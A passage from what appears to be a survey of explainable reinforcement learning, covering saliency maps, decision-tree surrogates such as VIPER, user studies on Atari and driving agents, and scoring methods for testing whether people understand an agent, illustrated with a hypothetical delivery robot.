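The second case is weaker evidence against the maps. Changing the score made the agent play worse, so the map correctly marked the score as important, but it didn't show how the score affected play. The correlations between the change in the agent's rewards and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was significant.

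Three claims about two games are too few to estimate how often such claims are wrong, especially because Atrey and colleagues picked behaviours that were unusual, interesting or well known. They conclude that a map is a way to come up with explanations, which somebody then has to test. For the delivery robot, the test would be to put up the barrier and see whether the route changes, and smudging the stairwell in the camera picture is a poor substitute for that.

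### Checking the maps against the network

A saliency map may poorly reflect what the network computes, regardless of how people interpret it. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods that make these maps by changing the input, using agents for four games and 1,000 frames from each.

Their first test scrambles the network's learned parameters one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer was scrambled, even though that layer has the greatest effect on the decision. Measuring only the action the agent chose, instead of adding up all the actions, largely fixed the problem.

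The second test starts with the whole frame hidden and reveals about 1% of it at a time, starting with the pixels that are brightest on the map. If the map is right, the agent's output for its chosen action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured this separately for the value of the situation and for the advantage of the chosen action over the others. In the delivery robot's picture, the goal matters for the value of the situation, and the stairwell matters for the advantage of the action.

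No method did well at everything. Covering parts of the image with a plain black square was among the best methods for the value of the situation, and SARFA was the best for the advantage of the chosen action. Both did well only when the test hid pixels in a way that suited the method. When the test hid pixels behind random colours, randomly generated maps beat all five methods on the chosen action's advantage in two of the four games.

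Designers often adjust a method until its maps look reasonable, which makes the maps more convincing but not more accurate. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept those that did best on the second test. Few designers will try that many, but scrambling the output layer is a quick way to catch a map that has little to do with the agent's decision.

### Adding maps to a summary of behaviour

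The most thorough test on people combined maps with policy summaries. For *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) recruited 133 people online from the US, the UK and Canada, only 19 of whom had taken an AI course or done AI research. Everyone first played Ms. Pacman and had to pass a quiz on the rules. Those who would see maps also had to pass a quiz on how to read them.

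The researchers trained three agents. One earned the normal points, another earned points only for power pills, and the third lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants watched five short clips of each agent. They were split into four groups of 33 or 34 people, which differed in whether the clips were random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and in whether they were plain or had a green saliency map.

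The program made these maps by passing the network's output for the chosen action back through the layers, rather than by blurring. Each pixel received a share of the output, and the shares added up to the whole output.

In the first task, people described each agent's strategy in writing and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it, such as power pills or ghosts. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. In the second task, they saw two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, and they earned a bonus for each correct choice. The researchers left out people who hadn't watched enough of the videos, 5 from the first task and 11 from the second.

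| Clips | Score for picking objects | Chose the better agent | Satisfaction in the first task, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected, with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Selecting the clips helped. People who saw selected clips picked objects significantly better, both without maps (p = .008) and with them (p = .00003). They also chose the better agent significantly more often without maps (p = .014), but not with them (p = .18).

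The maps made no significant difference to any of these results. The effect closest to significance was with random clips, where the share of correct choices between agents rose from 54% to 65% (p = .062). With selected clips, maps raised the average score for the written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = .088), mainly because people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pacman. The clips were better than the maps at revealing each agent's goal.

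With random clips, people who saw maps scored about half as well at picking objects as people who didn't. Judging by the p-values, the tests could detect only improvements, not harm.

Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Less than a third of the reasons participants gave in the first task mentioned the green areas, and an even smaller share did in the second. One person wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Others found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video.

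Some people who did use the maps drew the wrong conclusion. In pilot tests, participants thought an agent was good when the highlighting was spread over the screen, because the agent seemed to be considering more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned which information mattered. People familiar with machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. In the main study, those with AI training chose better between agents when they had maps, but each group included only four or five such people, so this is weak evidence.

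### Why a map shows where but not why

A map can come close to fully explaining a picture classifier's answer. But Huber and colleagues point out that with an agent, the viewer also has to work out how the bright area affects the agent's actions over many later steps. For example, a map that highlights the stairwell at junction J doesn't show the fall, the 10% risk or the 20 points.

The formula used by Greydanus and colleagues doesn't even show whether the stairwell counts for or against the short route. Blurring the stairwell raised that route's score from 5 to 8, and this change of 3 gives a saliency of 4.5. If the robot instead earned points for passing stairs, the blur might lower the score from 5 to 2, which would also give a saliency of 4.5. The viewer would see the same bright spot for both robots, though their reasons are opposite. Some methods keep the plus or minus sign, which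 would distinguish the two robots, but the viewer would still have to guess the rest of their reasons.

Two projects try to add the missing reason. *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (2023) trains an extra network to label the purpose of an action, such as hovering, and draws a separate map for each purpose. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), the agent chooses what to highlight by predicting what an observer would infer from it. It highlighted the obstacles and the areas where it earned reward, and left out areas that would have suggested a different goal. The results so far are only example pictures, with no measure of what people learn from them.

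Septon and colleagues chose reward bars over saliency maps for their own studies, partly because the Ms. Pacman study had found the maps lacking.

Despite these criticisms, maps do help with some questions. The students found the hint pixels, and in the study by Anderson and colleagues, maps seemed to help people notice the role of the agent's health. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced SARFA, used chess positions to test its maps on people and reports that they were easier to interpret than earlier kinds. Chess suits maps well because the board is static and every piece has a known role.

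A saliency map can also help people find the reason for an agent's behavior even when the map doesn't show it. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the ghosts were dark on the maps of a Ms. Pacman agent that played poorly, so they checked the reward function and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

### Graphs and other pictures

Developers also plot an agent's score during training, or draw charts that place situations close together when the network treats them alike. Greydanus and colleagues argue that a score curve shows little about how an agent decides, and that the charts mean little to people without a background in machine learning.

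A causal graph is easier to read because it consists of named things joined by arrows. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) draws such graphs for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two armies gather resources, build barracks and fight. Experts first choose what to count, such as each side's workers or barracks. A program then replays the agent's games and estimates how a change in one count affects another when the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow if at least about 95% of its estimates show an effect in the same direction. One chain of arrows ran from the agent's barracks to its long-range units and then to fewer heavy enemy units, which matches a strategy that a player would recognise.

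The graphs describe patterns in the agent's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading them as its internal reasoning. Some of the arrows also depend on the level of certainty required, and eight disappeared from one overall graph as the researchers raised that level from 90% to 99%.

Eight experienced strategy game players, with an average of more than 1,000 hours of play, tried the graphs. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated an overall graph of the agent's games and local graphs of single moments.

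| Statement | Overall graph | Local graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with the explanations | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| I am confident the agents will act as explained | – | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | – | 4.00 |
| Consistent with the agents' strategies | – | 4.75 |

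The study also tested understanding by asking participants to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct with the local graphs, compared with four out of eight without them. Without the graphs, participants could look back at earlier moments and see how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the group was so small.

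Even these experts needed some help. One was puzzled by two opposite arrows between two kinds of unit, which showed each kind reducing the other, until the experimenter explained that the agent had to choose which to build. Someone who had never played a strategy game would probably need more help.

### When a saliency map is worth showing

A saliency map suits a person who wants to know whether the agent uses a given part of the picture. A safety officer might ask whether the robot turns away because of the stairwell or because of the sign next to it. The officer can recognise both, so a map that marks only one of them is a useful answer. A caretaker who asks why the detour is worth two extra steps would learn more from reward bars.

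Before showing the map to anyone outside the team, the designers should test what it suggests by changing the scene. They can take down the sign, leave the stairwell open and check that the robot still goes the long way. The map should also show what influenced the action the robot chose, and it should change when they scramble the network's output layer. If it fails either check, its tidy appearance will make a wrong explanation more persuasive.

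Judging by the Ms. Pacman study, the choice of which moments to show matters more than the colouring. A few still pictures of important decisions are probably easier to follow than a video with shifting highlights. Huber and colleagues suggest showing the clips first, adding maps only when people ask for them, and explaining each map in words. They haven't tested this combination, but it would prevent at least some of the misreadings they found. A caption for the delivery robot could be "The robot changes its route if we hide the stairwell, but not if we hide the sign."

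## Replacing the policy with a simpler model

Clips and saliency maps cover only the situations that someone chose to show. An auditor who has to rule out dangerous behaviour wants an explanation that covers every situation and is short enough to read. The usual candidate is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions like the one Narayanan and colleagues used to describe an agent's moves in a maze.

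### A readable policy or a readable copy

Developers can train an agent in the form of a tree from the start, or train a neural network as usual and then fit a tree that imitates it. Researchers call such an imitation a surrogate model. Its fidelity is the share of decisions in which it agrees with the original policy.

If the delivery robot runs the tree, the tree shows everything the robot will do, including its mistakes. If the robot runs the network instead, the same tree is only a description of the network, and it may be wrong in the one situation the auditor cares about.

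Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are readable by design and 34 on surrogates. Half of the surrogates are trees, and the rest are graphs, programs, rules and equations.

One reason to fit a surrogate is that trees are hard to train directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, compared the two approaches on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A method that trained a tree directly reached 104.3 points out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while a tree copied from a network scored all 200. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which uses neural networks to train a tree policy directly, points out that a surrogate performs poorly when a tree can't approximate the original well.

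### How VIPER fits a tree

The method that Bastani and colleagues used for copying is called VIPER. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record the states it enters, with the action it takes in each.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost.
3. Draw a sample of the records in which states with a higher weight come up more often, and fit a tree to that sample.
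4. Run the tree, record the states it leads to, and label each one with the action the network would have taken there. Add these to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and keep the tree that does best in a final comparison.

The weight is the gap between the state's value and its lowest Q-value, much the same measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

Step 4 is needed because a copy gets into situations that the original avoids. If the tree makes one wrong turn at junction J, the delivery robot ends up at E, beside the stairwell. Records taken only from the network's own runs might not include E, in which case the tree would choose the right action there only by luck.

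### A surrogate that is right 99.7% of the time

To see what the weights do, suppose that the long route is blocked in one run out of 100 and that the robot's state now includes whether it is blocked. When it is, the robot takes the short route. At J, the long route is on the left and the short route is on the right. At E, the goal is straight ahead and the stairwell is on the right.

A program fits a small tree to this policy, which comes to three rules:

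- If the long route is blocked, turn right.
- If it isn't and the robot is at J, turn left.
- Otherwise, go ahead.

In 100 runs, the original robot makes four decisions on each of the 99 long trips and two on the short one, or 398 in total. The tree matches 397 of them, a fidelity of 99.7%. The exception is at E, where the tree sends the robot right, into the stairwell, so a robot that ran the tree would fall every time the long route was blocked.

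The rules also read well. A caretaker would expect the rule "If the long route is blocked, turn right" at J, and few people would think to check it at E.

A second tree handles E correctly but classifies a dark corridor as blocked. In five runs out of 100, it sends the robot the short way without good reason.

| Policy | Agreement with the original | Points lost in 100 runs | Falls in 1,000 runs |
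|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Tree with the mistake at E | 99.7% | 27 | 10 |
| Tree with the mistake about dark corridors | 98.7% | 5 | 6 |

A program that counted every mistake equally would choose the tree that leads to a fall into the stairwell, because that tree makes one mistake and the other makes five. VIPER reverses the order by giving a mistake at E a weight of 27 and a mistake at J a weight of 1, so the first tree's total is 27 and the second's is 5. E makes up about one record in 27 in the sample that VIPER draws, up from one in 398.

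The average score is not much better than fidelity at revealing the mistake at E. The original robot averages 5.99 points per run. A robot following the tree with that mistake averages 5.72, less than 5% lower, even though it falls ten times as often. The only reliable way to find the mistake is to test the tree with the route blocked.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap between how often a copy agrees with the original policy and how well it performs can be arbitrarily large. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor. A side exit near the left end leads to a large reward, and the right end has a reward that is smaller by less than one point. The best policy goes left and takes the exit. A copy that always goes left earns nothing because it misses the exit, even though it agrees with the best policy everywhere else. Always going right earns almost the full reward, despite disagreeing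 with the best policy almost everywhere. Lengthening the corridor increases the always-left copy's agreement with the best policy, but that copy still earns nothing.

Like the HIGHLIGHTS scores, the weights are only as reliable as the network's Q-values. If a network has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action instead. The weight then measures how unlikely the network is to choose its least likely action, rather than how much reward that action would lose. Weighting also can't help with states that are missing from the records. For example, a hundred runs of the delivery robot have a 37% chance of including no blocked route.

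### What a proof about the tree covers

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. They made a simplified version of Pong in which the player has to keep a ball from passing the paddle. Both the network and a tree with 31 nodes (questions plus final actions) got a perfect score in testing. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

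The researchers repaired the tree by adding a question at the top that led to a safer action in that region. The program then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. An auditor who asks whether a system ever does something forbidden wants this kind of proof, which clips can't provide, however many there are.

But the proof applies only to the tree. The network didn't have this fault, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether it has others. Checking a network directly is much slower. For the Atari version of Pong, they measured how far the inputs could change before the paddle's action changed. This took under three seconds per situation for a tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of the five situations, and in the fifth the program hadn't finished after an hour. If the auditor needs a guarantee, the developers should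 run the tree instead of the network, and then it no longer matters how faithfully the tree copies the network.

### Programs, state machines and sentences

A tree can split on only one quantity at a time, which makes some simple policies look complicated. With its usual rewards, the delivery robot should take a detour whenever the number of extra steps is less than 30 times the risk of a fall. A program can make that comparison in one line, whereas a tree would need a separate question for each number of extra steps. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that turns a trained network into a program that people can read and edit. An engineer who spotted the mistake at E could correct that line by hand, but the correction would protect people only if the robot ran the program.

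A state machine suits agents that need a memory. It is a chart of a few modes joined by arrows, each labelled with what triggers the change. Suppose the delivery robot reaches L1 and only then finds that the long route is blocked. It turns back, and at J everything looks the same as before. A tree that used only what the robot can see would send it left again. A state machine would have one mode for "long route not tried" and another for "long route blocked", with different actions at J.

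Many people would rather read a sentence than any of these charts. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that describes a robot's policy in words and answers general and specific questions about it. Hayes and Shah applied it to handwritten rules and to reinforcement learning with either a table or a neural network, and say it helps non-experts diagnose faults.

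Someone might ask the delivery robot, "When do you turn right?" A program can answer by collecting every state in which the robot turns right, describing each in everyday words, and looking for the shortest description that fits all of those states and no others. The answer is "at the junction, when the long route is blocked" for the original policy, and "when the long route is blocked" for the tree with the mistake at E. The faulty policy has the shorter description, and the only sign of the danger is that "at the junction" is missing.

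### Size, performance and readability

Bastani and colleagues report how large a tree had to be to match or nearly match a network.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 127 | 20 | 21 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

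The loss in performance is small in every row, but the larger trees are hardly readable. In Atari Pong, gaining the last point makes the tree six times as large. Without VIPER's weights, the same score took a tree of 7,967 nodes, so the weights make the tree much smaller. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

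Whether a tree with 769 nodes is too large depends on what the reader wants to do with it. If its 384 questions were evenly balanced, following one decision would take about nine of them, which a patient person can manage. Checking the whole policy means reading all 384 and keeping track of how they combine.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the effort of these two tasks separately, without human readers. They use the time a computer needs to work out one action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes for the effort of reading the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, they first write out each policy as plain Python code, one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same readability score however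 large they were.

Researchers fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks. These policies were decision trees, weighted sums, trees whose tests use weighted sums, and very small neural networks. The trees ran faster than the neural networks. When readability was measured by size, though, a neural network could score as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

On simple control problems, the small policies almost always performed as well as the networks they imitated, but on simulated robots and Atari games they performed worse on average. No type of policy was best for every task. The best compromise was a small neural network for LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and a tree for Pong. Up to a point, making the LunarLander policy more readable did not reduce its performance. None of the small policies could solve Seaquest, a game whose state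 has 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong.

These measures make it possible to compare thousands of policies, too many to test with volunteers. In support of the measures, Kohler and colleagues show that they lead to similar conclusions to earlier user studies, although those studies tested classification models rather than agents. A computer also takes the same time to answer "is the stairwell less than a metre away?" as "is feature 13 less than 0.81?", while a person doesn't, so the measures can show that a policy is too long to read but not that a short one makes sense.

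### Which form people could use

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave people the same policy in different forms. The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. It was a tree with three levels of questions, which the researchers chose from 200 policies that people had specified for an earlier project. Participants saw it as one of the following:

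- the tree itself
- a paragraph of text that a program generated from the tree with a template
- a simplified text with plainer wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four were accurate and complete, so any difference between them came from their form. This also means the study can't show how people cope with a surrogate that is sometimes wrong.

The researchers recruited 231 people online, of whom only 46 reported any computing experience. Everyone began with a one-minute video of the car. The car reached a finish line in the video shown to half of the groups and crashed in the video shown to the other half, although the same policy controlled it in both. Participants then watched four eight-second clips, predicted what the car would do next from five options, and said how confident they were. They repeated the task with an explanation and filled in a questionnaire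 about how useful and easy it was.

People who had the tree got significantly more predictions right than people who had either text. The researchers also calculated a score that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones, and measured how much the score rose once people had the explanation. On a scale from −8 to 8, the estimated advantage over the simplified text was 2.5 for the tree and 1.4 for the program.

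But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, so a designer who chose the form by people's preferences would have picked the one that helped them least. Participants also found the program harder to use than any of the other forms, and one who lacked the background for it called it "functionally useless".

The more computing experience people had, the less they preferred the texts to the program. In the prediction task, the simplified text did relatively better among people with little experience, so the tree's advantage may be smaller for non-specialists than it was overall. But expertise alone is unlikely to explain that advantage, because four out of five participants reported no computing experience.

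Seeing the car crash significantly worsened people's attitude to the explained car, meaning they found the idea of using it less pleasant or less wise. It didn't change how useful or easy they found the explanation, whether they intended to use it, or how well they predicted the car's behavior. The effect on trust is unclear because the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test. A bad first impression may therefore make people like a system less without making them understand it less.

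The tree in this study had at most seven questions, all about things like lanes and other cars, and participants could look at it while they answered. Nobody has shown that the result holds for a tree with hundreds of questions.

### A tree whose questions have no meaning

Driving and cart-pole come with quantities that people can name. An agent that learns from pictures has only pixels, and a tree over thousands of pixels would be useless. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, let a neural network reduce the pictures to a short list of numbers first. Their procedure for Atari games is:

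1. Run the trained agent for 1,000 games and record what it sees and does.
2. Use a neural network to turn each set of four frames into 16 numbers, called features.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to the agent's choices. The method, SHAP, comes from game theory and divides an output fairly among the inputs.
4. Fit a tree and two kinds of equation to the recorded features and actions.

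The contributions from step 3 help describe the agent, but the program doesn't use them to fit the surrogates. Unlike VIPER, ReShap gives every state the same weight and never collects states from the surrogate's own runs. In the experiments by Kohler and colleagues, a single round of imitation worked worse than repeated rounds.

The trees nevertheless played well. In Ms. Pacman they scored almost the same as the two agents they imitated, and in another Atari game, RoadRunner, they scored 98.9% and 102.7% as much. A third agent took the same action throughout both games, so every surrogate copied it perfectly. This shows why fidelity should be compared with that of a trivial rule. A delivery robot that went straight ahead in every state would agree with the original in 298 of 398 decisions, or 75%, but would never get past J.

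LunarLander was harder. For one agent, the tree agreed with the original in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its score. One of the equations agreed in only 73% of states and earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues conclude that the score should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to run the surrogate. But neither surrogate would serve someone who wants to understand the original agent well, because the equation lands the spacecraft far better than the agent does and the tree lands it far worse.

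The trees for the Atari games are difficult to read for a different reason. To find out what the Ms. Pacman agent does in one situation, the reader checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, in that order, and arrives at action 7. This is very readable by Kohler and colleagues' measures, but only the neural network can compute feature 13, and nobody knows whether it has to do with a ghost, a wall or the score. A person can follow the steps without learning anything about the game, and can't use the tree to predict what the agent will do by watching the screen.

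In LunarLander, the features are physical quantities, so the same kind of tree makes sense to a reader. One path means "if the spacecraft is falling fast and isn't turning anticlockwise, fire the main engine". A tree over 16 computed features, by contrast, is readable only in the sense that the reader can carry out its instructions. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features lack meaning and plan to label them using models that handle both images and text, though somebody would then have to test the labels.

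Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels so that they fit on the page, but calculated fidelity and scores with the full trees. The reported figures therefore don't apply to the trees the reader sees, which are simplified versions of the surrogates.

In the human study, 50 people received the Ms. Pacman tree and feature values for four cases, and worked out the tree's action in each. The researchers recorded their answers, response times and trust in the tree. This tests whether people can follow a tree, not whether they understand the agent, and the study didn't compare the tree with any other form of explanation. The questions also don't seem to fit the tree printed in the paper. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the printed tree starts with feature 13. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim that the surrogates remain comprehensible.

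### Letting a language model write the explanation

Qian and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe the surrogates in words. They instructed it to follow the path through the tree, name the action, and translate the numbers into a reason that fits the game.

For the Ms. Pacman example, the model followed the path through the tree correctly and explained that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This describes the tree accurately but doesn't explain the action in terms of the game, because nothing in the tree links the features to ghosts or pellets. A model that followed the instructions more closely would have had to invent a reason.

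The language model's text also contains a mistake that a non-specialist would be unlikely to notice. The agent took action 7 in 75,899 (99.7%) of the 76,141 recorded states that end at this point in the tree. The text presents this as a sign that the agent is highly certain, but the percentage measures how consistently the agent acted, not how sure it was. The delivery robot goes left at J whenever that route is open because it is worth 6 points and the other route is worth 5. It would go left just as consistently if the other route were worth 5.99.

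This is one example, and the human study tested the tree, not the texts. The closest evidence from 2026 is He and colleagues' work on reward models, where fewer than half of the statements from a specially trained language model passed both accuracy tests. That model had to guess what a network responds to, which is harder than reading a path off a tree. The path is probably the most reliable part of such a text, and the reasons the language model adds deserve more doubt.

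A template avoids invented reasons because it can only repeat what is in the tree. Tambwekar and Gombolay generated one of their texts with a template, and people made worse predictions with it than with the tree. If the tree is small enough, it makes sense to show it next to the text. If a language model writes the text, the designers can give it to people who can't see the tree and ask them to predict the tree's action in new situations. They can also change a feature given as the reason in the text and check whether the action changes.

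Even a text that passes these tests describes only the surrogate. Given the delivery robot's faulty tree and a robot standing at E, a careful language model would write "The robot turns right because the long route is blocked." That describes the tree accurately, but the robot would actually go straight ahead, and the designers would find this out only by putting it at E and watching.

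## Testing whether people have understood

An accurate explanation can still leave its reader with the wrong idea. A caretaker may read the delivery robot's three rewards, find them clear, and still wrongly expect the robot to take the short route. Asking "did you understand?" won't reveal the mistake, because the caretaker would say yes. A useful test is a task that people can do only if they have a good mental model, which is the picture of how the agent works that they use to predict what it will do.

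Researchers rarely test whether people have understood an explanation. Saulières counted 238 papers through 2024 that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them (23%) included a user study. The share that checked what people had learned is probably smaller, because researchers who do involve people commonly ask for their opinion of an explanation, such as how comprehensible it seems (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

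### Six kinds of test

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests for people who have received an explanation of a reward function: describing the agent, picking its features, choosing between behaviours, and demonstrating the best behaviour. Other researchers ask people to predict what the agent will do, or to decide when to rely on it.

| Test | Question about the delivery robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
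| Describe the agent | How does it decide which way to go? | Somebody has to interpret the answers |
| Predict its next action | Which way will it turn at J? | People may guess correctly |
| Pick its features | Which of these earn or lose it points, and which count most? | People may know the list but not what follows from it |
| Choose between behaviours | Which of these routes is best for the robot? | With few options, guessing works well |
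| Demonstrate the best behaviour | Draw the route that would earn it the most points | A wrong route can score almost as well as the right one |
| Decide when to rely on it | The floor on the long route is wet. Do you let it carry on? | Always saying yes works well if the agent is usually right |

Asking people to demonstrate the task tests whether they understand the reward function, while asking them to predict what the agent will do tests whether they understand the policy. The correct demonstration and the correct prediction differ for the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin they had earned points for. Someone who understood the reward function perfectly would draw a path to the coin and make a wrong prediction. None of the six tests directly measures understanding of the value function. To test whether a dispatcher understands it, the designers could show two moments from different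 trips and ask which delivery is likely to go better from there.

### What the scores mean

To test whether people know the features, Sanneman and Shah give them a list on which only some features are real. People pick the ones they think the robot uses and give each a relative weight. Let H be the set of claims the person makes, counting each feature they pick and each comparison between two weights, and let R be the set of claims that are true of the robot. The score for feature selection is

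FS = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

The numerator counts the claims in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. The delivery robot's set has six claims, made up of three features (falls, deliveries and steps) and three comparisons (a fall outweighs a delivery, a fall outweighs a step, and a delivery outweighs a step). Suppose a caretaker forgets deliveries, imagines a penalty for noise, and ranks falls first, steps second and noise third. That also makes six claims, of which three are right. The two sets contain nine different claims, so the score is 3/9, or 0.33. The same formula can score written descriptions once somebody has turned them into features and comparisons.

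The score depends only on the order of the weights, so someone who thinks the robot loses 1,000 points for a fall can score a perfect 1 and still be wrong about what the robot will do when the barrier goes up.

For choices between behaviours, the score is the share of questions that the person answers correctly. If q_H is the set of the person's answers and q_R the set of correct ones, then

PE = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|

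PE stands for preference elicitation. For a demonstration, the score depends on how much reward the person's path would earn:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*)

Here ξ* is the best path, ξ_H is the path the person draws, and R is the total reward for a path. The fraction is the share of the best possible total reward that the person's path does not earn.

Now take a caretaker who knows all three rewards, ranks them correctly, and still thinks that the robot takes the short route from J. That route is worth 5 and the long one 6, so

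BD = 1 − (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.83

| Test | Caretaker's score | Average score from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | 1 | – |
| Prediction at J | 0 | 0.5 |
| Choice between the two routes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best demonstration | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The 0.83 means that the caretaker's route would earn the robot 83% of the highest reward it can expect. This score measures how much reward the mistake loses, which here is little. A coin toss would still do better, even though 0.83 sounds like a good result. The 0 for prediction means only that one answer was wrong, whether from a slip in the arithmetic or a complete misunderstanding. The 1 for features shows that the caretaker understood the explanation of the rewards, and also that knowing the rewards was not enough to predict the route.

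Sanneman and Shah also propose adding the four scores with equal weight. If the caretaker's written description is as good as their choice of features, the total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.83 = 2.83 out of 4. That is fairly high even though the caretaker would clear the wrong corridor every day, so it is better to report the scores separately.

In the formula for demonstrations, R has to be the expected return, because a single lucky trip on the short route earns 8 points and would give the caretaker a score of 1.33. The best path also has to have a positive total. If a robot earned nothing for a delivery and lost 30 points for a fall, its long route would be worth −4 and its short route −5, so the caretaker's wrong answer would score 1.25, more than the 1 a perfect answer gets. Measuring from the worst path instead of from zero would fix this, but it would make the scale even more lenient. The delivery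 robot's worst path ends in the stairwell and is worth −22, so the caretaker would score 27/28, or 0.96.

Testing people on one situation isn't enough either, because the choice of situation can decide who scores higher. Suppose a second caretaker believes that the robot always turns left at J, where the long route starts. This caretaker gets full marks for prediction and demonstration without knowing anything about falls. When the barrier goes up, the robot switches to the short route, so the second caretaker is now wrong and the first, who expected the short route all along, is right.

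### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to judge explanations by their effect on what people do, which they call actionability. They accept that opinions help show what people prefer, but warn that opinions may depend more on how a question is worded and who answers it. Besides having people predict an agent's next action, they suggest the following measures for people who look for faults in the agent or work alongside it. The examples here use the delivery robot.

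| Measure | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent's goal | Which of these four goals did the designers train it for? | Somebody has to train an agent for each goal |
| Name its next sub-goal | Is it heading for the lift or the charging point? | Nobody has an agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal |
| Say what would change its action | What would make it take the short route? | Some explanations already contain the answer |
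| Time taken | How long did the caretaker need to answer? | The times vary for many other reasons |
| Result of the teamwork | How many parcels did the robot and the caretaker deliver together? | A team can do well without any explanation |
| Conflict | How often did they get in each other's way? | This is hard to measure |

They also see two problems with the popular test of predicting the agent's next action. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so predicting one correctly doesn't show much understanding. The explanation also can't mention the action, even where that would be the most natural thing to say.

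In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tried the goal test on 100 people recruited online. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals they thought it had. Each participant did this four times with each of four kinds of explanation.

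| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Chart and description of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence about its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most of the reward forecasts' small lead came from the agent that tried to lose a life. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus signs. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

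Saliency maps and sentences about the next action were at a disadvantage in this comparison because each explains only one decision, and one decision, like the delivery robot's detour, usually fits several goals. The results are a good reason not to expect people to work out an agent's goal from a saliency map, but they don't show that such maps are useless.

### When people like an explanation but don't learn from it

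In the same study, people rated how well they understood each kind of explanation and how easy it made the task. Neither rating correlated with how many goals they got right. Their confidence in individual answers was also unreliable, since more confident answers were more often correct with the videos but less often correct with the sentences about the next action. Towers and colleagues found that people were generally overconfident.

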